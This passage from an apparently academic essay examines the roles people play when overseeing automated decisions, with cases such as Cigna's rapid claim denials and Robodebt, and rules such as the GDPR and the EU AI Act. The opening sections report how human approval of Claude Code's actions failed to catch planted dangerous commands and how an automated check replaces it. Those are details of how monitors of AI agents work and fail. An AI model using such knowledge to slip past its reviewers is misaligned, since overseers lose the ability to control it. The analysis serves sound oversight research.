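Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. The comparison also does not report *f*, here the share of safe commands that the testers or the check would have blocked. Still, the testers missed more than six out of seven obvious dangers, so it is hard to call them a working safeguard.

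Testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Fatigue is the natural explanation, though testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach fifty prompts. Many ordinary users had already removed the friction. About half of the active users on the command line had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

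Users can approve fewer of an agent's actions without paying less attention. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent run for longer without approving each step, but they interrupt it more often. In Baum and Laux's terms, they have changed from gates to switches. They may be saving their attention for when something looks wrong.

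### Skills that supervision wears away

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage lasts longer than a session and that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise AI agents get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. An experienced programmer becomes less familiar with the code, and a beginner may never learn to write it well enough to find mistakes. If developers train the agent on users' approvals, tired users will reward plans that are easy to skim, and the next version will produce more of them.

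They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work goes on. The distinction is fair, but it does not show that the loss is permanent. Much of their evidence on lasting effects comes from early studies and self-reports, and the experiment with the testers measured attention over one session, not skill over months. Bainbridge's older findings about operators make the worry plausible, and a company could check it by having its programmers do some tasks without AI every few months and comparing the results.

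Mitchell and colleagues also recommend "strategic friction", which is meant to slow the reviewer's thinking more than the system. A reviewer might have to record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or state which assumption her approval rests on. They would combine this with breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice at the underlying work. They concede that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Judging by the Claude Code figures, reviewers could also start to click through these questions without thinking if they appear fifty times a day, so the questions would be better saved for a few consequential steps.

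Anthropic's automated check also leaves the user as a backstop in Bainbridge's sense. If it blocks the agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. The user may have seen none of the earlier steps, but she has to decide on actions for which the software could not find an acceptable alternative.

### The human as an interface

Someone in an interface role may have no authority over the decision but can still influence it. If a patient says her chest feels "funny" and the doctor has to enter either pain or palpitations, the program's assessment may depend on which one the doctor picks. In that case, a doctor who only enters information can affect the result more than one who signs it at the end.

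People also care how news reaches them. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a family who were upset when a hospital had a human doctor tell a patient through a robot's screen that he did not have long to live. The family felt that such news should come from someone in the room, so a more accurate prognosis or a second doctor to check it would not have resolved their complaint.

A person serving as the interface needs accurate information about the decision, the skill to translate between ordinary language and the program's categories, and enough time to listen. Like the agency's spokesperson, this person also has to make clear what they cannot change.

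### Keeping the job

A "warm body" needs even less, because the role exists to keep a person employed. Crootof and colleagues note that this role puts the interests of the human in the loop ahead of those of the people the decision affects. A rule that keeps drivers in automated lorries protects their wages but could make shipping more expensive and, if the drivers intervene badly, cause more accidents.

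Protecting jobs can still be a good reason to keep a human in the role. Pasquale argues that meaningful work matters for people's self-worth and for the way communities govern themselves, and that wages fund the spending the economy depends on. These arguments don't require the worker to outperform the machine, but they leave open whether the work is still meaningful once the machine does most of it. For example, a driver who is paid to sit in a cab all day with nothing to do may get little self-worth from the job.

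People who want to protect a job often argue that the worker catches errors. Crootof and colleagues observe that the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and that lawyers and fighter pilots also insist that machines cannot replace them. These groups have an interest in the outcome, but they could still be right. Doctors improved on the AI in three of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined.

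Asking what would change the speaker's mind can separate a safety argument from a job-preserving one. Suppose a drivers' union says that automated lorries need a driver for safety, and three years of records then show that lorries without drivers crash less. Someone who cared only about safety would drop the demand, while anyone who still wanted the driver would have to defend the job on other grounds, such as the towns that depend on those wages. Presenting a case for jobs as a case for safety hides alternatives, such as laws that require better software to improve safety or pay for retraining to protect incomes.

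### Proof that something was done

Crootof and colleagues compare a stand-in to ceremonial royalty, who appear on special occasions and have to symbolize something. A stand-in may also do useful work. For example, a caseworker whom a minister mentions in parliament may be excellent at correcting errors, but the minister could make the same statement if the caseworker were not.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe this gap between appearance and reality with a four-cell grid. One axis is whether a human has meaningful influence over particular cases, and the other is whether a human seems to have it.

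| | A human influences the case | No human influences the case |
|---|---|---|
| **A human seems to be involved** | *Manifest humanity:* a doctor uses a scan to make a diagnosis | *Skeuomorphic humanity:* a clerk turns away a driver whose insurance card is digital, and has no authority to make an exception |
| **No human seems to be involved** | *Faux automation:* workers type up receipts that an app's users believe a machine is reading | *Full automation:* a machine draws lottery numbers |

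Designers call a feature "skeuomorphic" when it imitates an older version of a product, as a phone camera's shutter click does. The click is harmless and tells people that someone has taken a photograph, but a clerk without authority can do harm. The driver assumes that a good argument might work and spends time making one instead of looking for someone who can change the rule. The public may also believe that officials are exercising discretion, and so never debate whether it wants the process automated.

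Faux automation misleads people in the opposite direction. Customers of Expensify, an app for expense claims, were dismayed to learn that strangers had been reading receipts that contained personal details. When a social network's human moderators make a mistake, users who blame software will demand less automation, even though more automation might fix the problem. Faux automation also hides working conditions. A small delivery robot on the Berkeley campus appeared to drive itself, but workers in Colombia, paid less than two dollars an hour, were sending it directions every five to ten seconds.

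Google's Duplex, which telephoned businesses to make bookings, misled people in both ways. Its voice was so realistic that some of the people who answered thought it was human. Some customers also thought the machine was doing work that humans did. Google later admitted that humans started about 25% of the calls and intervened in about 15% of the rest, so a human took part in roughly 36% of them.

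Brennan-Marquez and colleagues do not treat every mismatch as a fault. They think a care robot with a human manner might be good for an elderly patient, even permanently. They find it much harder to justify hiding a human's involvement, and the closest example they offer is a firing squad in which nobody knows who fired the fatal shot.

The grid is clearest for a process in which the human always or never has influence. The benefits caseworker would move between cells during a single morning, because she has real influence over a flag with two different dates of birth but little over the fruit picker's flag. Both claimants receive a letter with the same signature. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge that people can know a human is involved and still misjudge the human's role, which may be the most common mistake people make about official letters.

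### Seconds per case

The best-documented example of nominal involvement comes from health insurance. In 2023 ProPublica reported, based on internal records, that doctors at Cigna, a large US insurer, had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. The company's system let them do this without opening the patient's file, and they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, published by Becker's, quotes a former Cigna doctor: "We literally click and submit." One medical director refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

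The doctors could have reviewed only a small share of the claims carefully, even if their review times varied widely around the 1.2-second average. At that average, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent all of that time on five-minute reviews, they could have reviewed only 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total. The medical director would have needed 5,000 hours in one month to give 60,000 claims five minutes each.

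Cigna (2023) replied that the system was simple software that matched the treatment code a doctor submitted against a list of diagnoses, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm. It said the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. It added that the review covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that doctors could appeal or resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

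These points are relevant to how much harm the refusals did, but not to whether a doctor reviewed them. If matching the codes is enough to decide a case, the doctor adds no medical judgement and the signature is a formality. A case that does need medical judgement can't get it in 1.2 seconds. According to Becker's, many states require medical directors to review patient files, which would give an insurer a reason to keep a doctor in the process either way.

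The right to appeal is also weaker evidence of sound decisions than it seems. PBS reported that US health insurers issued more than 49 million refusals in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them, or roughly 100,000. Some customers who didn't appeal presumably accepted that the insurer was right, but many may not have understood the refusal or may have decided that a small bill wasn't worth the trouble.

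Comparable figures for benefits and policing are harder to find, and the evidence from Michigan's fraud findings and Durham's risk tool is less direct.

### What a low override rate can mean

An override rate is the share of a machine's outputs that reviewers reject. It mixes two things, since a reviewer can reject outputs that are wrong and outputs that are right. With the symbols used earlier for the machine's error rate (*e*), the share of errors caught (*d*) and the share of correct outputs overturned (*f*):

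override rate = *e·d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

Suppose three caseworkers each review 1,000 flags and dismiss 30 of them. All three have an override rate of 3%.

| | False flags | False flags dismissed | Correct flags dismissed | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, excellent reviewer | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor software, reviewer who misses most errors | 300 | 30 | 0 | 270 |
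| Poor software, reviewer who dismisses at random | 300 | 9 | 21 | 312 |

The excellent caseworker and the one who picks files at random can have the same override rate. A higher rate would not necessarily be better, because a reviewer who dismissed half of all flags at random would look very independent. A low rate can even result from good oversight. If the caseworkers report every false flag and the designer repairs the software each time, the caseworkers will eventually have few false flags left to dismiss.

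The rate is more informative alongside other evidence. Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission prompt but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are willing to disagree with it. However, they may reject a plan because of taste rather than danger, and the planted commands showed how many dangers people let through. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting such errors, which they call canaries. They would also check whether reviewers take longer over complex cases. A caseworker who spends the same eight seconds on a name mismatch and a year of irregular wages is probably reading neither. Their other check is whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

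Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. The agency can reduce this risk by telling caseworkers that some flags are planted, revealing each one right after they decide, and making sure that no real claimant gets a letter because of a test. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people adapt to whatever their managers measure. If the agency rewards long reviews, caseworkers can leave a file open without working on it. Good results are harder to fake when the agency tests caseworkers with errors they can't pick out in advance, or has someone else re-decide a random sample of old cases from scratch.

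### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues argue that organisations can use the phrase "human in the loop" to present a system in the best possible light without disclosing its possible drawbacks. They call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. Confusion between the engineering and everyday senses of "loop" makes this easier, because the phrase can suggest that a person has active control when they only receive information.

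They propose a test for claims that a system has a human in the loop. The reader should first ask whether the human is involved in training the system or in making decisions with it. If the human is involved in decisions, the reader should ask what effect the human has and whether there is evidence for it. If the human has no evident effect, they consider the claim likely to be humanwashing.

Their main evidence is the meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. Across more than a hundred studies, combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, with losses on decisions but gains on creative tasks. This is good reason not to assume that a human improves decisions. It does not show that the human has no effect, because a combination can do worse than the better partner and still do better than the weaker one. The finding is also only about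 performance, and a judge who never changed a recommended sentence might still give the defendant a hearing worth having.

The test is useful for finding doubtful claims but too broad as a definition. Greenwashing involves misleading people, and an agency that has never measured its reviewers may be careless without trying to mislead anyone. The charge is fairer when an organisation presents a human as a safeguard but knows, or could easily find out, that the human does not act as one. Cigna's refusal letters seem to meet this standard, because a doctor's signature suggests that a doctor considered the claim, and the company could see from its own records how little time the doctors spent. The company's public reply fits the charge less well because it openly described a process in which software matches codes.

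Anthropic did the reverse when it published figures that made human approval look ineffective. It had a commercial reason, since it was replacing approval prompts with its own automated check, but users learned more from the figures than they would have from an assurance that a human approves every command. Companies can therefore measure and disclose what reviewers do, at least when disclosure suits their interests.

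Wilson and colleagues do not measure how common humanwashing is, but they plan surveys and fieldwork to find out what reviewers actually do. They want people to use the word "loop" much more selectively, which would remove one source of confusion, though a minister could switch from "human in the loop" to "human oversight" and be no more informative. Claimants would learn more if the minister told parliament how long caseworkers spent on each flag, how many planted errors they caught, and whether they could see a claimant's monthly earnings.

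## Several roles in one person, and what laws ask for

A caseworker's role affects how long she should spend on a flag and what she should see on her screen. The table lists what an organisation has to provide for each of the nine roles.

| Role | Power to change the outcome | Insight | Time | Independence from the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Yes, over single results | The facts of the case and the software's usual mistakes | Enough to check each result | High, because her mistakes should differ from the software's |
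| Resilience | Yes, over the whole system | The system's present state | As much as the failure allows, plus practice beforehand | High, because she may have to work without it |
| Justificatory | Yes to vouch for a decision, no to report it | What really produced the decision | Enough to reconstruct the reasoning | Some, if she vouches for the decision |
| Dignitary | Yes, if listening is to make a difference | The person's circumstances | The most, because she has to listen | Enough for the person to persuade her |
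| Accountability | Yes, for blame to be fair | Whatever would have revealed the mistake | Enough to have prevented it | Little |
| Interface | No | The program's categories and ordinary speech | Enough for a conversation | None |
| Friction | No | None | She only has to use it up | None |
| Warm body or stand-in | No, presence alone is enough | None | None | None |

The first five roles all call for some power, insight and time, but the insight differs from role to role, so an agency may not get all five by providing these once. To correct the fruit picker's flag, the caseworker needs to see monthly earnings. To justify the letter, she needs to know that the software averaged them. To treat the claimant with respect, she may need to know that the claimant lost her home last winter, which has no bearing on the calculation.

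### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

She needs causal power, meaning her actions can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option". She needs epistemic access, or enough knowledge to recognise a risk and an action that would reduce it. She needs self-control to choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion or a very dull job can prevent this. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning she wants what her role requires. A caseworker who knowingly signs false demands against foreigners lacks them.

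Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. An effective overseer is therefore someone who is morally responsible for reducing the risk and has fitting intentions.

Power and insight in the table correspond to causal power and epistemic access. Time mostly supports epistemic access, though an override available for only a split second also takes away causal power. Independence supports epistemic access, because a judge who sees a high risk score first tends to notice the evidence that agrees with it. It also supports fitting intentions, which a personal stake in the result can weaken. The table has no column for self-control because an agency cannot supply it directly and can only design a job that people can concentrate on.

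The conditions are hard to apply in advance because they depend on words such as "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness because a factory robot and an admissions program call for different amounts of knowledge and power. But the radiologists who looked at knee scans had the power to override the AI, relevant training and presumably good intentions, and their final diagnoses were still less accurate than the AI's. Perhaps they did not know enough about when to trust it, but nobody could have established this without looking at their results. The four conditions are therefore better for explaining why oversight failed than for certifying that it will work.

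*Keeping an Eye on AI* judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. It also names three preconditions for monitoring a system and two for intervening in it. Each of them can fail in the fruit picker's case:

1. **Availability of information:** the caseworker's screen shows only yearly totals.
2. **Detection:** the monthly earnings are on the fourth tab, and she has two minutes.
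3. **Interpretation:** she sees several months without pay and concludes that the claimant hid income.
4. **Capability:** she recognises seasonal work, but she has no authority to dismiss the flag without written proof.
5. **Feasibility:** she has the authority, but the only person who could confirm the work is at an orchard that has closed for the winter.

The same letter goes out every time. Training the caseworker would help with interpretation and perhaps detection, but it would not add the monthly figures missing from the screen.

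Poland's employment service had several of these problems at once. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups, which determined how much support they received, and advisers could override it. The EDPS reports that advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, so some advisers had very little of the causal power that the rules gave them.

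### Three roles at one desk

Suppose the benefits agency appoints its caseworker to correct flags, justify the letters and answer for them. Sterz and colleagues define fitting intentions relative to a particular role. The caseworker therefore needs three sets of intentions, and acting on one can mean neglecting another.

Correcting can conflict with justifying. If the agency replaced its matching rule with a machine-learning model whose flags are wrong 5% of the time, her review would add 35 errors over 10,000 flags, as in the earlier example of a fairly accurate machine, because she would dismiss more true flags than false ones.

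As a corrector, she should therefore defer to the model. But suppose a claimant rings to ask why she thinks he owes money. If she is honest, she has to tell him that she has no view about his case and is relying on a model that is right nineteen times out of twenty. The model's accuracy is a good reason for her to sign, but it isn't a fact about him that he could dispute, so her answer won't help him prove that his flag is false if it is. She cannot defend the decision as her own because she did not judge his case.

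With a difference of only 35 errors, the agency should probably keep her judging cases, because claimants who receive reasons they can dispute will expose some of the remaining mistakes. If her review added a thousand errors, deferring would be better, and the agency would have to find another way to show claimants which facts led to the flag. (Someone who thinks that respect requires a human to endorse a grave decision would accept more errors before deferring.)

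Her duty to answer for decisions can also make her a worse corrector. Suppose she thinks a flag is 60% likely to be false. To avoid errors, she should dismiss it. But if her manager reprimands her for dismissing true flags and not for signing false ones, dismissing this flag carries a 40% risk of a reprimand and signing it carries none. The EDPS describes the same fear among operators, who might not override a system in case it turns out to be right.

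Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to have mixed effects. Someone who may have to explain her decisions could pay closer attention, but she could also avoid overriding the system if every override means writing a report. The agency could reduce this second effect by also asking for reports on a random sample of signed letters, so that she couldn't count on avoiding a report by agreeing with the software.

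Being held responsible for a decision can also make her less candid when she justifies it. A letter may be bad because she had only two minutes and could not see the claimant's monthly earnings. If she could lose her job over the letter, she has a strong reason to leave this out, so her explanations would be least honest in the cases where honesty would help the claimant most.

All three roles also take time from the same working day. Thirty files in seven hours leave 14 minutes for each. If checking a file takes eight minutes, writing the reasons ten and recording the decision four, she needs 22 minutes per file and can finish only 19 in a day. If her target stays at thirty, she will have to cut something, probably work that her manager does not count.

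Targets had this effect in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. Its software compared tax records with the income welfare recipients declared, spreading annual income evenly over fortnights, much as the agency's software spreads earnings over months. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded the number of notices over accuracy. It treats this as a failure of fitting intentions, since staff could in theory override the software.

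That diagnosis is partly right, but it puts too much weight on the employees' state of mind. Managers had given them a job in which a careful reviewer looked unproductive. Sterz and colleagues describe a conflict that is plainly in the job itself. A human resources manager must invite only the best candidates to interview and also prevent unfairness in the software's rankings. If she can remedy unfairness only by inviting people who appear less suitable, she cannot fully carry out both duties, however good her intentions.

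The obvious solution is to divide the roles between people, as Baum and Laux do with their layers of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes a similar division between people who correct single outputs, developers who look for patterns over time, and compliance officers who enforce the rules. But the paper also applies its template to a hiring process with two designated overseers, and finds a risk that responsibility would become diffuse. An agency that divides the roles should therefore write down who has which duty.

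At the benefits agency, the caseworker could correct the flags, and a colleague with the power to reopen cases could explain decisions to claimants who phoned. The manager who sets the time per file could be accountable for the letters, so that the person who took the blame could also change the working conditions.

### What forty-one policies asked for

Lawmakers have seldom chosen between these roles. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and papers about particular risk-assessment tools, and sorted them into three types by what they emphasised.

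Twenty documents, all of them laws or bills, restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen emphasised human discretion, including all ten that concerned risk tools in US criminal justice and child welfare. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin, for example, accepted risk scores in sentencing as long as judges could decide how much weight to give them. The remaining seven required "meaningful" human input. None defined the word precisely, but Green identified three common elements: the human must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must consider all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm.

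A stand-in can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions if the ban is read literally. A policy based on discretion gives the reviewer power but doesn't guarantee insight or time. The requirement of meaningful input comes closest to the corrective role.

Green argued that bans on solely automated decisions changed little where public concern was greatest, because judges and social workers already made the final decisions there. The bans also gave organisations a reason to have someone approve automated decisions without properly reviewing them. A right to human review afterwards helped only people who knew about it and had the means to use it. He concluded from the research that people with discretion to override algorithms tend to do so at the wrong times. Policies that relied on human oversight therefore gave false reassurance and made it easier for governments to adopt bad tools.

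### The GDPR and two credit companies

The best-known law of the "solely" type is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

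The person who provides this intervention has a fairly clear job. She has to listen and be able to change the result, which combines the corrective role with the weaker form of the dignitary role. But a human who takes part before the decision can keep Article 22 from applying at all, and the Article does not specify what this person should do.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by adding such a person. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice also worried that SCHUFA's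 argument would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain a score if it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it.

By this reasoning, the caseworker's signature alone doesn't settle whether a debt letter is an automated decision. The answer also depends on how strongly she relies on the flag. The ruling doesn't fit this case exactly, because the agency runs its own software and no second company is involved. Frequent agreement with the flag is weak evidence that she defers to it, so a court would need to know what she looked at before she signed.

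In February 2025, the Court ruled on a case in which an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had led a mobile phone company to refuse someone a contract costing ten euros a month. It held that the person could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complex formula would not. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh the competing interests.

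This would help the fruit picker a great deal, because an explanation of the procedure actually applied would have to mention the averaging. But the Court strengthened the justificatory function without assigning it to a human, so software could print the explanation on its own.

The GDPR guarantees this explanation for solely automated decisions. If the caseworker takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 may no longer apply, and the claimant could be left with a weaker right to know what the software did, even though the caseworker is there to protect her.

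An agency that read Article 22 as calling for a corrector would give the caseworker the monthly earnings and check how many mistakes she caught. If it read the Article as protecting dignity, it would have her hear the claimant before it collected any money. If it thought a human's presence was enough, it would only print her name on the letter. Green reports that European data-protection authorities have rejected this last reading, because they require more than a "token gesture".

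### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives the human a more definite purpose. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

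Overriding an output belongs to the corrective role, and stopping the system belongs to the resilience role. The Article also adds some friction for remote biometric identification, since two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Article does not require the overseer to explain a decision or listen to the person affected. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but the duty falls on the organisation, which can choose who or what writes the explanation.

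Sterz and colleagues find the list in Article 14 uneven because it puts a concrete requirement, a stop button, alongside a very vague one, a proper understanding of the system's limits. They also point out that the list mentions the system's output but not its input, although a mistake may be visible only in the input, as when the caseworker needs to see monthly earnings. They think it odd that automation bias is the only psychological problem the drafters included. In several of the clinical studies, relying on the AI too little was a more common mistake than relying on it too much, which makes this omission look more serious. An overseer who had learned only to distrust the machine would satisfy the Article's requirement on automation bias but might make more mistakes.

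The Act may not cover the agency's present software. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists certain systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk, and the Act's own list covers systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits. But the software must also count as AI, which means that it infers from its input how to produce an output. The agency's program only carries out a rule that people wrote, so Article 14 would probably not apply to it, even though its averaging causes the false debts. Article 14 would apply to a machine-learning replacement.

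The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring systems already in service into compliance. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the oversight duties have not changed.

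According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines also state that human involvement cannot take a system out of the high-risk category, because it does not change the system's purpose. This removes an incentive that the GDPR created, since adding a human can keep the Article 22 restriction from applying. Under the AI Act, the organisation must provide human oversight because the system is high-risk.

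Organisations still have little official guidance on how to provide that oversight. The draft guidelines cover only classification and leave the requirements for high-risk systems to later documents. Technical standards are also unfinished, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) confirmed in late November.

A corrective reading would require an agency with a machine-learning model to have a trained reviewer with enough time and information to reverse wrong flags, and records showing whether she did. A resilience reading would require someone on duty who could stop the letters and had practised doing so. A less ambitious agency might buy software with an override button, show its staff a training video and argue that these measures were "appropriate and proportionate", which is all that Article 14 requires of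 them. Sterz and colleagues expect that the courts will have to decide what counts as effective.

### "Meaningful" in Britain and California

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

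The Act also allows organisations to automate most significant decisions, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. As under the GDPR, the person who intervenes afterwards has a corrective role and, to some extent, a dignitary one.

Parliament did not specify what purpose the earlier involvement must serve to be meaningful. If the purpose is to correct errors, the caseworker needs enough information and time to find a mistake, and the power to act on it. If the purpose is dignity, she also has to consider the claimant's circumstances. If she is there to justify the decision, she must be able to give her own reasons for it. The phrase "in the taking of the decision" does rule out the agency's spokesperson, who may talk helpfully and at length with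 a claimant but takes no part in deciding the case.

The caseworker who defers to an accurate model is harder to classify. She may have excellent reasons for signing every letter, but she doesn't judge any particular claimant's case, so her involvement hardly seems meaningful on any of the three readings. If so, the agency could still let her defer, but it would have to treat the letters as automated and offer the safeguards. This seems a good result, because claimants could challenge the model's mistakes and nobody would have to pretend that she had considered their cases.

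The regulations that California's privacy agency adopted in 2025 are more specific. They apply when a business uses automated technology to replace or substantially replace humans in making significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing. To count as involved, a human must know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

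Suppose an employer's software ranks 200 applicants and shows a recruiter the top ten. She reads those ten applications carefully, and she could reject the top-ranked applicant. She seems to meet all three requirements for those ten. But nobody reviewed the other 190, so the software appears to have decided those alone. An employer that wanted to rely on her involvement would have to give her a realistic way to examine applications from the whole list.

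The regulations imply a corrective role, since the reviewer must analyse the output and be able to change the result. She does not have to explain anything to the applicant or answer for the decision. If the employer has no reviewer who meets these requirements, it must tell people about the technology, explain its use on request, and usually let them opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. An employer that read the rules as protecting applicants' dignity might offer the appeal even where it didn't have to.

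The table compares the four sets of rules. The second column lists roles whose tasks the rules explicitly describe, because none of the four sets uses the names of the nine roles.

| Rule | Describes | Implies | Leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | None | Corrective and dignitary, when a person asks for human intervention | What a human who takes part before the decision should do |
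| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Corrective and resilience | Friction, for biometric identification | Whether the overseer has to explain, listen or take blame |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | None | Corrective and dignitary, when a person asks for human intervention | What the involvement has to be meaningful for |
| California's privacy regulations | Corrective | Dignitary, when a person appeals | Whether the reviewer has to explain or take blame |

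### How far the newer rules answer Green

Rubber-stamping has become riskier for organisations. After the SCHUFA ruling, a company cannot rely merely on someone else having made the final decision. California's three requirements closely match the elements that Green found in policies on meaningful input. Still, in Britain and California, as under the GDPR, an organisation that involves a human properly can avoid duties it would otherwise owe to the people affected, so it has a reason to describe its reviewers' work as generously as it can.

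People also still have to pursue their own cases, so the rights to contest a decision do not help a fruit picker who trusts the letter and starts repaying money she does not owe.

The AI Act goes furthest towards answering the criticism that oversight excuses bad tools, because it also sets requirements for data quality and accuracy that a provider cannot meet by pointing to a human reviewer. Under Article 27, public bodies and some companies must also assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it, and describe their arrangements for human oversight. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes a draft questionnaire to help them. Describing the arrangements does not test whether they work, however. The agency could accurately describe a caseworker who has two minutes per file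 and no monthly earnings on her screen.

None of the four sets of rules explicitly requires an organisation to show, before using a system, that its reviewers catch more errors than they add. Green thought the vast majority of the research counted against human oversight. Sterz and colleagues consider the results mixed, and the clinical studies support that view. Mixed results make Green's general conclusion look too strong, but they support his demand for evidence, because an agency cannot know in advance whether its own reviewers will help.

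## Why oversight is needed, and what the lists of roles leave out

An agency that tests its reviewers, as Green recommends, may still not know whether it needs them. Suppose the benefits agency finds that its caseworker catches 300 errors a year and adds 100, and that 250 of the errors she catches occur because the program averages seasonal earnings. Her review reduces errors overall. But if a programmer corrected the calculation, she would catch only 50 errors and might still add about 100. Calling her role corrective describes what she does about errors, but it doesn't establish whether a person should be doing it.

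### The argument from omission

This problem affects every list of roles, and the argument runs as follows:

1. A role is a description of what a human contributes to a decision.
2. To show that oversight is needed, one must also establish what defect or claim creates the need, to whom the organisation owes the oversight, why it takes a person and not a better model, an audit or an appeal, and when the need would end.
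3. The lists of roles do not establish these things.
4. So the lists cannot show that oversight is needed.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A defect is something wrong with the system, such as a high error rate, while a claim is something a person is entitled to even from a system that makes no mistakes, such as a hearing. Who is owed the oversight determines who may complain about its absence and who may give it up. A claimant can decline a hearing, but she can't give up the public's interest in the agency paying the right people. Comparing oversight with other remedies matters because human oversight is only one way to reduce errors.

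Asking when human oversight could end shows what kind of reason someone has for it, though the demand may seem excessive because people keep many safeguards indefinitely. If no evidence about the software could make the caseworker unnecessary, then either claimants are owed a person however good the software is, or the agency is keeping her out of habit.

It would be too strict to forbid oversight until somebody had settled all of this. A hospital that has just bought a diagnostic program does not yet know how the program fails, so it is sensible to have a doctor check the results. This lack of knowledge justifies oversight only for a time, because the hospital will eventually have a record of the program's failures.

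The third premise is largely true of the classifications, and some of their authors say so. Baum and Laux note that their distinction between gates and switches clarifies structure but does not guarantee that an arrangement meets any normative requirement. Goldenfein's three legal forms concern whom the overseer works for. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists what the goals of human oversight should be among the fundamental open questions, although its own definition of oversight already includes reducing risk as a goal.

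### What Crootof and colleagues set out to do

The argument weakens *Humans in the Loop* much less than it first appears to, because the paper does not try to prove that humans should be included in decisions. Crootof and colleagues call the nine roles "possible reasons" that policymakers might have for including a human, and they advocate neither for nor against delegating a decision to an algorithm. They also warn that putting a human in the loop successfully may not be worth the effort, because it can take detailed and expensive regulation.

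The list of roles also has to come before any justification for them. If nobody has decided whether the caseworker is there to catch errors or to listen to claimants, nobody can examine whether that role needs a person. Once a regulator has named the role, critics can challenge it.

The omission matters more when someone uses the list to make policy. Crootof and colleagues suggest that companies that describe and defend their reviewers' roles well could earn a "safe harbor", meaning lighter scrutiny. A company might then describe a reviewer's role accurately, give her everything the role requires, and receive lighter scrutiny for a safeguard that a small change to the software would make pointless. A regulator could prevent this by also requiring the company to compare the reviewer with the alternatives.

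### Reasons that explain a policy and reasons that justify it

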